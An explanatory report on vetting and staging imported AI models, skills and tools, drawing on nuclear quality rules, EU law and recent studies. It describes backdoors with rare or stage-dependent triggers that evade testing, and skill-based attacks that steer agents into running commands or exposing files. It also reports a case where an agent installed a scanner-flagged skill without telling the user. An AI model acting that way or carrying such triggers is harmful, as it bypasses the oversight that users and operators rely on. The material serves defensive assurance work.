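The NRC accepts a good performance record as evidence, but not as a substitute for examining the part or how it is made. Industry-wide data must also apply directly to the characteristics that matter and to the buyer's intended use. By this standard, a coding model's thousands of downloads would count for little, and its maker's success with a chatbot would count for even less. The NRC's definition of dedication starts with tests, inspections or analyses done after delivery and adds the other methods as necessary.

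The guidance also tells the buyer to verify during manufacture any property that can't be verified after delivery, such as whether the component has a backdoor. But few suppliers on a public hub would let an importer watch the training or give it a trustworthy record. The importer then has weaker assurance, and should give the component less power to do harm.

The NRC lists several factors for deciding how much checking a part needs, including how much a failure would affect safety, how complex or unusual the part is, and how far tests can show that it works. Large AI models do badly on the last two because they are extremely complex and tests cover only a tiny share of their possible inputs.

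The comparison does not hold for sampling. A buyer of a thousand relays can test some of them and infer the quality of the rest if the batch is uniform. Copies of a model with the same digest are identical, so testing more of them would be pointless. The importer has to sample inputs instead, and an attacker can choose an input that the sample doesn't include. Although the NRC worries about counterfeit parts, a relay normally has no hidden trigger that makes it fail on command.

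Nuclear buyers can also rely on other people's tests. A buyer may use an accredited laboratory without surveying it first if the accreditation covers the tests it needs, rests on an on-site assessment in the past 48 months, and doesn't allow the laboratory to subcontract the work. Under separate NRC guidance, the buyer must still do its own technical evaluation and document the critical characteristics. If a third party has surveyed a supplier, the buyer must check that the survey covered the characteristics that matter for its own plant. Importers of AI components could apply the same rule. The Kimi K3 assessment would fail it for the software company's purposes.

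In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets developers who have tested a whole reactor design in a federal demonstration programme use the results when they apply for a commercial licence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Some commenters feared that the rule would weaken independent oversight, but FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the NRC as saying that nothing in it lets the agency skip its own review. An importer reading someone else's evaluation could likewise list where the tested version, prompt, tools and tasks differ from its own.

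The nuclear rules may loosen. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for an alternative set of quality rules, under which the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers where it considers that appropriate. Buyers would then presumably have more responsibility for judging suppliers.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes hiring and credit scoring. A coding assistant would not normally be in this category, but a tool that ranks job applicants would. The Act's *Article 15* (published online by the European Commission) requires these providers to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. According to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the starting dates are 2 December 2027 for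 the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. Under *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company can hardly sign an agreement with an anonymous account on a hub, so this rule could keep many downloaded models out of high-risk systems, however well they do in tests.

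An importer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on how these responsibilities divide along the supply chain.

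The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies much more widely, to hardware and software products sold in the EU. If the software company builds the model into a product, it has to exercise due diligence on the model as a third-party component. The Act's introductory text, available on EUR-Lex, suggests one or more of four actions, depending on the risk:

- checking that the component's maker has shown that it complies with the Act, for example through a CE mark
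- checking that the component gets regular security updates
- looking it up in public databases of vulnerabilities
- running additional security tests

Testing is therefore only one option, and a low-risk component may not need it. This approach is sensible for ordinary software, but the first three actions would probably not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. An importer could follow the suggestions and still know very little about the model's behaviour.

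The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that this duty of due diligence extends to any free and open-source component a manufacturer integrates, but that people who share code publicly without commercial intent generally fall outside the Act. Whoever released the company's model on the hub may therefore have no duties under the Act, leaving the company responsible. If the company finds a vulnerability in the model, it should fix the problem in its own product and tell whoever maintains the component.

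Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) adds that the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July, which isn't binding but which the authorities enforcing the Act are expected to follow. A company with 24 hours to report a problem needs to know quickly which of its products contain the affected model, so it should keep a record of the digests it has admitted.

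In the United States, the requirements depend heavily on the importer's industry and customers. The nuclear rules and the 2011 guidance for banks call for the buyer to check a component for its intended use, while the order that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies is based only on origin.

### Minimum evidence for each kind of component

The table below gives reasonable minimums for an ordinary company, in addition to anything the law requires. They follow from the same reasoning as the calculation, so they are stricter for components that could do more damage. A defence agency, or any other importer with a capable enemy, needs to do more.

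By these standards, once the unknown uploader's model has passed the file checks and a competence test, the software company can let it suggest code for programmers to review. The company should not let the model change the live customer database, because the company can't verify the supplier and its backdoor tests can't make up for that.

| Component | What it can do | Minimum evidence of origin | Minimum inspection and testing |
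|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Suggest text or code that a person reviews | A recorded digest and a named base model | A safe file format, a first load in a sandbox, and a competence test on the importer's own tasks |
| Model weights | Change data or send messages through tools | A verified signer whom the importer has reason to trust | The same, plus a backdoor search and a trial with the real tools on a copy of the data |
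| Adapter | Anything its base model can do | A recorded digest and the exact base model it was made for | The tests for model weights, run with and without the adapter |
| Dataset | Train a model | A recorded digest and a known source | A content screen, and a comparison with a model trained on trusted data |
| Dataset | Supply text that an agent reads | A known source and a record of who can edit it | A search for hidden instructions, and a trial with the agent in a sandbox |
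| Skill or tool | Read data only | A recorded digest and a local copy | A person reads the instructions and scripts, then runs them in a sandbox |
| Skill or tool | Write, delete, send or pay | A verified signer and a local copy | The same, plus a trial with the importer's own agent on a copy of the data |
| Hosted model | Process data that isn't sensitive | A known supplier | A competence test through the live service |
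| Hosted model | Process sensitive data or act through tools | A contract covering data use and model changes, and a check on which governments can compel the supplier | The same, plus a trial with the real tools and made-up data |

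## Enabling capabilities in stages

The software company shouldn't let its coding model change live customer records while the company knows the supplier only as an account name. Suppose the supplier turns out to be a small consultancy, which then signs the model and the database skill under an identity the company can confirm. The company can now consider giving the model write access, and it can do this through staged promotion. It would widen the component's permissions step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the last.

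Six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance recommends deploying agents incrementally, using them mainly for low-risk tasks, and not giving them broad access to sensitive data.

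### The five stages

Suppose the company wants the agent to handle customers' requests to correct their records, such as merging two accounts, which support staff do now. It could use these stages:

| Stage | Permissions | Evidence collected | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | None, and nothing may load the files | Digests, signatures, scan results and a person's reading of the skill | The component meets every admission rule | Delete the files |
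| Sandbox | Work on a copy of the database with made-up customers, without a network connection or real passwords | Results of the competence and backdoor tests, and a log of everything the agent did to the machine | Scores reach the thresholds set in advance, and someone has explained every unexpected action | Wipe the sandbox and return to quarantine |
| Shadow run | Read real requests and records, while software blocks every change | How often the agent's proposals match what staff did, and any proposal that would have destroyed data | 3,000 requests without a destructive proposal, and no more errors than staff make | Stop sending it requests |
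| Canary release | Change individual records for a small share of requests | Errors, complaints and lost data, compared with the staff's results on the same days | No lost data, and results no worse than the staff's | Give all requests back to staff and restore the changed records |
| Full use | Change individual records for all requests, but restructure tables only with a person's approval | The same, plus every action that the permission checks refused | None, but the permission lasts only while the evidence stays good | Return to the shadow run while staff take over |

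The company has to enforce these permissions in software, because a model can ignore an instruction not to write anything. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, recommends keeping passwords and general command tools outside the model's context. The survey also treats promotion as reversible, so an agent returns to shadow mode if, for example, it starts taking more actions that its evidence doesn't support.

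There is no general rule for setting the thresholds. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists evidence for promotion, such as how often people agree with the agent or override it, and how often it declines to answer. It leaves the thresholds to each operator, because an insurer and a support desk need different ones. CHAP also has a trial mode, in which the agent's output can reach its recipient but a person reviews every result. The company could work this way for the first few days of its canary release.

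A high success rate means little after only a few attempts. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter measure that their company, Zep AI, uses for skills that agents learn from their own past work. Zep calls a skill "established" only when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate passes a threshold. By this measure, 20 successes in 20 attempts count as 84%, and 100 in 100 count as 96%. An attempt counts only if a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed the result, so an agent can't get a skill promoted by reporting its own success. The same rule would work for an imported skill.

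The company should also test rollback. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put new versions of a simulated robot's skills through similar stages. When a new version went wrong after activation, rollback worked in 79.8% of cases. With a database, giving requests back to staff doesn't repair the records that the agent has already changed, so the company should practise restoring records before the canary release starts.

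In the same experiment, the task success rate was 67.4% with staging, lower than the 72.9% achieved by installing every new version immediately. But by the last of six rounds, 60% of the immediate activations were unsafe, while none of the staged ones were. The experiment covered upgrades to a robot's existing skills, so the exact figures won't carry over to a newly imported database agent.

### The gate out of quarantine

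Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate to decide what leaves quarantine. It starts from the supplier's claims. Training claims, which the supplier signs as attestations, describe how the component was made, including its data, code, software environment and settings. Release claims describe what an importer needs to know to use the component safely, such as its file format, any code it contains, scan results and the permissions it requires.

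The gate then looks for evidence to support the claims, using the signature checks, format rules and scans already described. It allows, quarantines or blocks the component and always records the reasons. If evidence is missing, the record lists what is needed to release the component from quarantine. If a trial load produces a clear sign of danger, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, the gate can block the component.

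Quarantine is useful because so few components on public hubs have signatures. A gate that could only allow or block would have to reject most components or admit them without evidence. The supplier's claim about permissions also helps in later stages. If the supplier claims that the database skill needs no network access, but the skill tries to open a connection in the sandbox, the company has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

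The gate is still a design and has no measured results. Tan and colleagues plan to test it against three kinds of attack and measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A high share would be weak evidence of safety, because a rule can fire without stopping the attack. They also plan to measure delays and false alarms, which will matter to any importer with hundreds of components.

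A gate's verdict has to reach the software that runs the component. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a test of a maintenance skill from the ClawHub registry. Two scanners had flagged the skill before the agent used any tool, but the agent went ahead without showing the user the warnings or asking for confirmation. The installation failed only because the sandbox didn't give the agent administrator rights. The company should therefore set its software not to load anything still in quarantine.

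### The shadow run

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a shadow run to find out how often real requests differ from test requests and whether the agent leaks private information in ordinary work. Customers write requests that no tester would think of, such as asking to merge an account with one that the company closed years ago. In the robot experiment, shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests had missed.

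A shadow run is harder to arrange for an agent than for a model that gives one answer. For example, an agent may have to merge two accounts and then correct the address on the merged one. If software blocks the merge, the agent still finds two accounts at the second step and may do something it would not do in real use. The company can avoid this by letting the agent work on a fresh copy of the affected records and then discarding the copy.

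A shadow run can cause harm even though the agent can't change anything, because the agent reads real customer data. The machine it runs on should have no network connection except to the company's own systems.

### How many requests a canary needs

Some faults appear only when a component does real work. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that even a fully automated release process can't detect every defect before real traffic arrives. A canary release therefore sends the new component a small share of that traffic, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

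The 3/n rule from the backdoor tests also gives the length of a canary run. The canary needs to handle about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 1,000 requests.

If a service gets 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the canary, the canary gets 1,000 requests a day and needs three days to reach 3,000. In that time it would produce about three faults on average, while a full release would produce about 100 a day.

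Smaller importers will find this number harder to reach. If the software company gets 200 requests a day, a 1% canary would receive two a day and take more than four years to collect 3,000. The company should get most of its evidence from the shadow run, which can include every request and would reach 3,000 in 15 days. It could then give the canary a much larger share of requests, such as a quarter.

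As in the backdoor tests, the rule assumes that the company's checks catch every fault and that the requests resemble later ones. For example, a three-day canary in the middle of a month can't reveal a fault in a job that runs only on the month's last day.

Detecting an increase in an existing error takes longer. Suppose staff make a mistake on 1% of requests and the agent makes it on 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 7,700 requests in each group. That would take the large service eight days and the software company much longer.

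*Canary Analysis* (2018) describes Google's internal system, which compares the canary with a control group and doesn't try to establish whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. To keep the comparison fair when ordinary software changes, *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the software release tool Spinnaker, recommends a control that runs the old version, starts at the same time and gets the same amount and type of traffic. Without such a control, a busy afternoon could look like a fault in the new version. Spinnaker also lets an operator mark a measure as critical, so that one bad result on it fails the whole canary. The company should mark loss of customer data as critical.

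Canary releases can prevent some incidents but miss many others. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimated that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud.

### Why a dormant backdoor can pass every stage

The stages mostly use ordinary requests, and a backdoor with a rare trigger does nothing on those. If the trigger is a phrase that turns up by chance in one request in a million, a canary with 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the phrase can wait for full use and then type it into a request.

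A trigger can also depend on the stage. It could be a date after the canary ends, or the model could behave well while its changes have no effect and start deleting records once its changes take effect. More requests won't reveal the behavior if none of them meets the trigger condition.

*SkillSentry* (2026) points out that skills can likewise hide harmful behaviour behind a trigger or harmless-looking code, so reading the files doesn't settle what a skill will do. The tool uses suspicious passages in the files to choose what to try in a test environment, and it reports a violation only if the skill causes an effect outside its advertised purpose. Choosing tests this way should improve the odds of setting off a trigger that leaves a trace in the skill's text or code, but a model's weights contain no such readable passages to guide the tests.

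The company should therefore set the permissions for full use as if a backdoor might be triggered the next day. It can limit the agent to the records of the customer who made the request, prevent it from deleting anything, and keep backups that the agent can't reach. A backdoor could then damage only one customer's records at a time, and the company could restore them.

### Metere's verification levels

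Having a person approve risky actions can also limit damage. In Metere's scheme, the amount of approval required depends on how thoroughly someone has verified the skill. Metere works at Enclawed, a company that shares its name with the open-source agent software behind the scheme, and so has an interest in the scheme's adoption.

The scheme separates reversible from irreversible actions. An action is reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself, as with a database change it can still roll back. Sending an email is irreversible. Each skill also comes with a declared list of the kinds of action it needs.

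| Level | What someone has established | Irreversible actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the declared list | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The same, and the skill has passed a trial with agents that try to cause damage | Those outside the list, and the software ends the session if its log doesn't match the changes that occurred |
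| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within the list | The same as for tested |

The operator sets the level before a session starts, and neither the agent nor the software can raise it during the session. The agent can't edit a skill without approval, and an edited skill must be verified again before the next session. In May 2026, Metere described the formal level as aspirational.

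Almost all the reduction in approvals comes when a skill moves from unverified to declared, a step that rests on the signer's professional reputation. Metere argues that importers shouldn't trust a skill because of a signature, but at this level the importer is trusting a reviewer's signature. That is better than trusting the supplier's, provided the reviewer is competent and independent. The software company should still keep table restructuring off the declared list, because otherwise the agent could restructure tables without approval. In one passage, Metere has the software refuse undeclared actions outright, which is safer than passing them to a person.

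The tested level adds a check that every change matches a logged action and every logged action matches a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check raised no false alarms and missed none of the planted faults. The perfect score is not surprising, because the faults were of four kinds that the check detects by design. The check compares only the type of action and its target, so if the agent writes the wrong address into the right customer's record, the log and the database will still match. Metere acknowledges this, and also that the check can't detect an agent that reads data and secretly sends it elsewhere.

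### Whether people read what they approve

Metere's case for verification depends on the claim that people who must approve everything soon stop reading. There is good evidence for this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

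The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own files. Anthropic was also making the case for a new product feature. However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents and found that only three read permission prompts carefully, while 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

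Metere goes too far in calling verification "the only path off" universal approval. In Anthropic's auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action in place of a person. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study, although nobody had verified a skill first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes approving a whole plan instead of each step, and automatically approving whatever happens inside a sandbox. It found no production use of screening that adapts to risk, but auto mode has since introduced it.

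Users seem to give plans more attention than single commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of its agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. The software company could therefore ask for approval only when the agent wants to restructure a table, and show the reviewer the whole plan, the number of records affected and the time of the last backup. Auto mode missed about one in nine dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

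### The audit of 11 agents

Approval settings help only if the agent's software applies them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, Cline and Qwen Code, in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (September 2026). They traced how text in a skill could reach sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file. They then installed test skills containing a unique marker and counted a vulnerability only if the marker reached the operation and a harmful effect followed.

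They found 104 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. In 49 cases a skill could make the agent run a command chosen by the skill's author, in 27 it could expose files, and in 22 it could change them. The remaining six involved network requests or running code. The tests used permissive settings, and none of the 11 agents turns on a sandbox by default.

Wang and colleagues also installed 633 real skills from public sources. In 743 of 2,963 trials (25.1%), a skill's content reached a sensitive operation by one of the vulnerable routes. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the skills were malicious, because many skills exist to run commands or fetch files, and some of the 104 vulnerabilities amount to an agent following its instructions. Ordinary skills use the same routes as an attack would, so an importer can't close those routes without breaking many useful skills. Wang and colleagues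 could carry out complete attacks after making small edits to copies of 15 skills.

Stricter approval settings helped some agents much more than others. Eight of the agents let users configure approvals, and those eight accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities. With the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 could still be exploited, including 22 of OpenClaw's 24, while OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe had none left. In nine of the 31 cases, the agent's software never checked the approval rule. In the rest, the rule didn't cover the operation, often because it treated reading a file as harmless. An importer should test whether its approval settings actually stop a forbidden action, for example by having a harmless test skill attempt one in the sandbox.

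The audit also found that none of the agents tracked whether an instruction came from the user or from a skill by the time a tool ran. Three agents did consider whether something came from a skill, but only to approve more actions automatically. OpenClaw, for instance, has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without asking the user. A skill from a stranger should get fewer automatic approvals. Installing a skill also gave its text more influence. When Wang and colleagues pasted the same text into an ordinary message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked.

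All the trials used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Another model might follow fewer harmful instructions, but switching models would not fix an approval rule that the software never checks.

### Checks just before a tool runs

Even a perfect admission test would leave some questions open, because no customer has asked for anything when the company admits the database skill. Just before the agent changes a record, the software can find out which customer made the request, what they asked for, which documents the agent has read since and exactly what it is about to write. It can still stop the change. *PACE*, the October 2026 work by Li, Wang and colleagues that proved a limit on admission testing, therefore puts a check at this point.

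*PACE* traces whether untrusted text or secret data could have influenced an action. It also works out what the action would do and compares that with what the user's request authorizes. For example, a customer's request to change their address authorizes that change but not the deletion of an account. The software derives this authority only from the user's request, so text in a skill or a retrieved document can't extend it.

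In tests with three models on eight sets of simulated attacks, *PACE* had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On one widely used set, AgentDojo, the strongest kind of attack on a GPT model succeeded every time without a defence and 8% of the time with *PACE*. The model completed almost as many ordinary tasks with *PACE* as without it. On another set, about 31% of attacks on the same model succeeded despite *PACE*. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, none of 30 attempts succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 without *PACE*. With only 30 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 11%.

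The proofs cover a stricter version of *PACE* than the one in these tests. In the tested version, an action that the first part blocks can still go ahead if the second part finds that the user authorised it. Without this exception, the system would refuse too much legitimate work. Even with it, one model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 67% to 33% in a smaller set of cases. The company should therefore include its run-time checks in the shadow run and count how many legitimate requests they would refuse.

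A check at this point can stop some attacks by a backdoor that has passed every earlier stage. If a trigger makes the model try to delete a thousand accounts, the software can refuse because no customer asked for that, even if nobody has found the trigger. The check offers much less protection when the harmful action looks like the requested one. A model stays within its authority when it writes a slightly wrong bank account number into the right record, or adds a subtle security hole to requested code. The company still needs people or other software to check the content in those cases.

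## Re-testing after a change

The software company's tests cover a particular combination of weights, prompt, database skill and agent software. When any of these changes, the company has to work out which results still apply.

A test result still applies if the change couldn't have affected what the test covered. If the company rewrites the agent's prompt, the weights stay the same, so the malware scan and any backdoor test that used only the weights still hold. The competence score no longer applies because it measured the model with the old prompt.

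| Change | Test again | Carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a model | Files, backdoors and competence | The test cases and thresholds, and what the company knows about the supplier if the signer is the same |
| New version of a skill or tool | A reading of every changed line, and a trial on a copy of the data | The reading of files whose digests haven't changed |
| New prompt or settings | Competence, and the trial with real tools | File checks and backdoor tests on the weights |
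| Quantisation | The new file, competence, and backdoor tests on the output | Evidence of origin, if the company did the conversion |
| Further fine-tuning | Competence, backdoors, and behaviour outside the new task | The origin and file checks of the starting model |
| Merging with an adapter | The merged model, as after fine-tuning | The origin and file checks of both parts |
| Installation beside other components | A trial with everything installed, and the agent's combined permissions | Tests of each component's own files |

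Earlier backdoor tests are still necessary after a model is fine-tuned on clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on harmless examples stopped a model misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original bad training data.

For small changes, the company can start with a fixed set of perhaps 50 old tickets and run the full tests only if the results look different. After a large change, the agent should go back to the shadow run before another canary release.

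### Binding approval to a digest

An approval protects the company only if the agent later loads the files that somebody approved. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose a system called SIGIL that checks this every time an agent loads a skill:

1. The developer submits the skill with a list of the permissions it needs. SIGIL hashes the content together with the developer's identity, the previous version and the time, and uses the result as the skill's identifier. Any edit produces a different identifier.
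2. At least five auditors examine that exact version and vote on it. Auditors with better records have more weight.
3. SIGIL stores an approved skill, or just its digest, in a registry that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. When the agent asks for the skill, a separate loader fetches it from the registry, or hashes the local copy and compares digests. If they don't match, the skill doesn't load. The model can choose a skill but can't skip the check.

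An update gets a new identifier and a new audit, and the old version stays available in the meantime.

Shen and colleagues made five altered copies of each of 50 clean skills. The loader blocked all 250, as any loader that compares digests correctly should. When they submitted the same copies as new versions, the auditors rejected 95.1%, so about one in 20 would have received a valid approval.

The check on the user's machine took less than half a millisecond. Fetching a skill from the registry brought the average total to between 52 and 158 milliseconds, depending on the type of registry.

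The company can use the same idea without a committee of auditors. It can keep its own list of approved digests where the agent can't edit it, and have the loading software reject any model whose digest isn't on it. Hashing a large model for every request would be too slow, so the company could hash the weights whenever a server starts and then keep the files read-only. This assumes that an attacker can't replace the loader, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

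### The draft on agent qualification

A skill's digest doesn't cover the model, prompt and settings that the company tested with it. *Portable Agent Qualification Statements for Consequential Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record that covers the skill, model, prompt and settings together. It is a July 2026 internet draft, a work in progress rather than an adopted standard, and it expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it.

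The record starts with a manifest that identifies the exact code, model, prompt, tools, relevant settings and test environment. An evaluator tests this combination and signs the results. A digest covers all the results, so leaving out a failed test invalidates the record. If the results meet the importer's policy for a particular job, an issuer signs a qualification statement with an expiry date.

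Before the agent takes a consequential action, the importer's software checks that the running combination matches the manifest exactly and that the request belongs to the approved job. A change to the prompt, a tool, the code, the model or a relevant setting requires a new qualification, unless the policy explicitly covered that exact change.

The check can return qualified, not qualified or indeterminate. The result is indeterminate when evidence is missing, outdated or ambiguous. The agent can't rely on the qualification after an indeterminate result any more than after a failed one, so a supplier gains nothing by withholding a bad test report.

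The exact match is a sensible default, but it could be a nuisance, because the agent would lose its qualification if the company corrected a spelling mistake in its prompt. The company could avoid this by testing several versions of the prompt in advance and listing them all in its policy. A general exception for "minor edits" would not satisfy the draft, and it would also be risky, because adding a single "not" can reverse an instruction.

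Qualification also doesn't authorise any particular action. An agent qualified to correct customer records still needs permission to change a given customer's address. The draft has a public implementation, but the same team wrote both, so there is no independent evidence yet of how well the scheme works.

### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI assistants send email, began secretly copying its users' messages to an outside address. It was an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI assistants through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

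Koi, the security firm that discovered the attack, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club, which seems to have been another of the developer's projects. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The assistant would not detect the copying because every message still went out normally.

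Koi estimates that around 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the tool. Koi calls this a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use.

The developer used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects, but the package imitated software from Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. An importer who checked Postmark's official documentation would therefore have had a reason to reject the package from the start. Checking that each update came from the same publisher would not have helped, because the publisher was the attacker.

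The tool's clean history was also shorter than the months over which Koi says it earned its users' trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the developer's first upload of the package to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. Fifteen versions in two days are weak evidence about a supplier, so importers should consider how long people have used a component rather than how many versions it has had.

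A simple re-test would have caught the change. The importer could have sent one message from a test account and checked the mail log for unexpected recipients, or compared the new code with the old and found the added line. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have given the importer time to do either.

After Koi contacted the developer, who then deleted the package from npm, no one could download it from there. People who had already installed it had to remove it themselves and change any passwords they had sent by email.

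### Fast updates and waiting periods

The one-day delay in Santos-Grueiro's study kept out most malicious releases, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) dates the disclosure to 26 September, nine days after the release. A seven-day wait would have ended two days before the disclosure, but a two-week wait would have been enough.

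In July 2025, GitHub added a waiting period, or cooldown, to Dependabot, its tool for automatic updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects up to April 2026 and found 135 that had adopted the cooldown. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with an identifiable motive. Seven days was the most common choice, used in 64.3% of the settings that included a general delay.

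Dependabot also allows different delays for major, minor and patch releases, but few projects use this option. An importer might let patch releases through faster because they usually contain small fixes. This can be risky, since a malicious release can also be numbered as a patch, as the postmark-mcp one was.

Waiting also delays security fixes, and Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research that associates outdated dependencies with greater security risk.

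How long the importer waits should therefore depend on what the update is for. If it fixes a flaw that attackers could use against the importer, as the Diffusers update did, the importer should read the changes, run a short test and install it right away. If it only adds features, the importer loses little by waiting two weeks. An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, so the importer should confirm the flaw through an independent source before skipping the wait.

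### Hosted models that change without notice

An importer can't hash the weights of a hosted model. Many providers offer version pinning, where a request names a specific version and the provider promises to keep serving it, but the importer has to trust that promise. Under Schrock's draft, the result would normally be indeterminate if the provider can point the model name to different weights.

Unannounced changes do seem to happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour, the study sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the endpoint has not changed, partly because of other users' traffic, so the study compared averages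 over 24 requests and counted only large jumps.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. They couldn't confirm what had happened. Two of the providers they contacted refused to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly. Two others didn't reply.

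This monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. It also can't distinguish new weights from a change of hardware, so an alarm justifies repeating the other tests but doesn't prove that the model is worse.

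Repeating the competence test is much less sensitive to changes. If the model's true success rate fell from 82% to 72%, two independent runs of 200 tickets each would show a statistically significant difference only about two-thirds of the time. Using the same tickets both times can improve the odds, but running all 200 every hour would be far too expensive.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for services that return only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. With the temperature (the setting for randomness) at its minimum, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on a border input it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The method finds border inputs by sending random inputs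 three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. The search usually takes fewer than 1,500 requests, and the monitoring costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

Such a test would also be useful when the provider is honest. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

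### Testing for a substituted model

A test for changes can't detect that a service has been selling the wrong model since the first day. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without regional restrictions. They tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers by comparing the answers with the known response patterns, or fingerprints, of different models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

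A fingerprint is strong evidence but not proof, and the three resellers may not represent the whole market. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pass doesn't show which model will answer next month. The easiest protection is to buy from the developer or from a reseller that documents where it sends requests.

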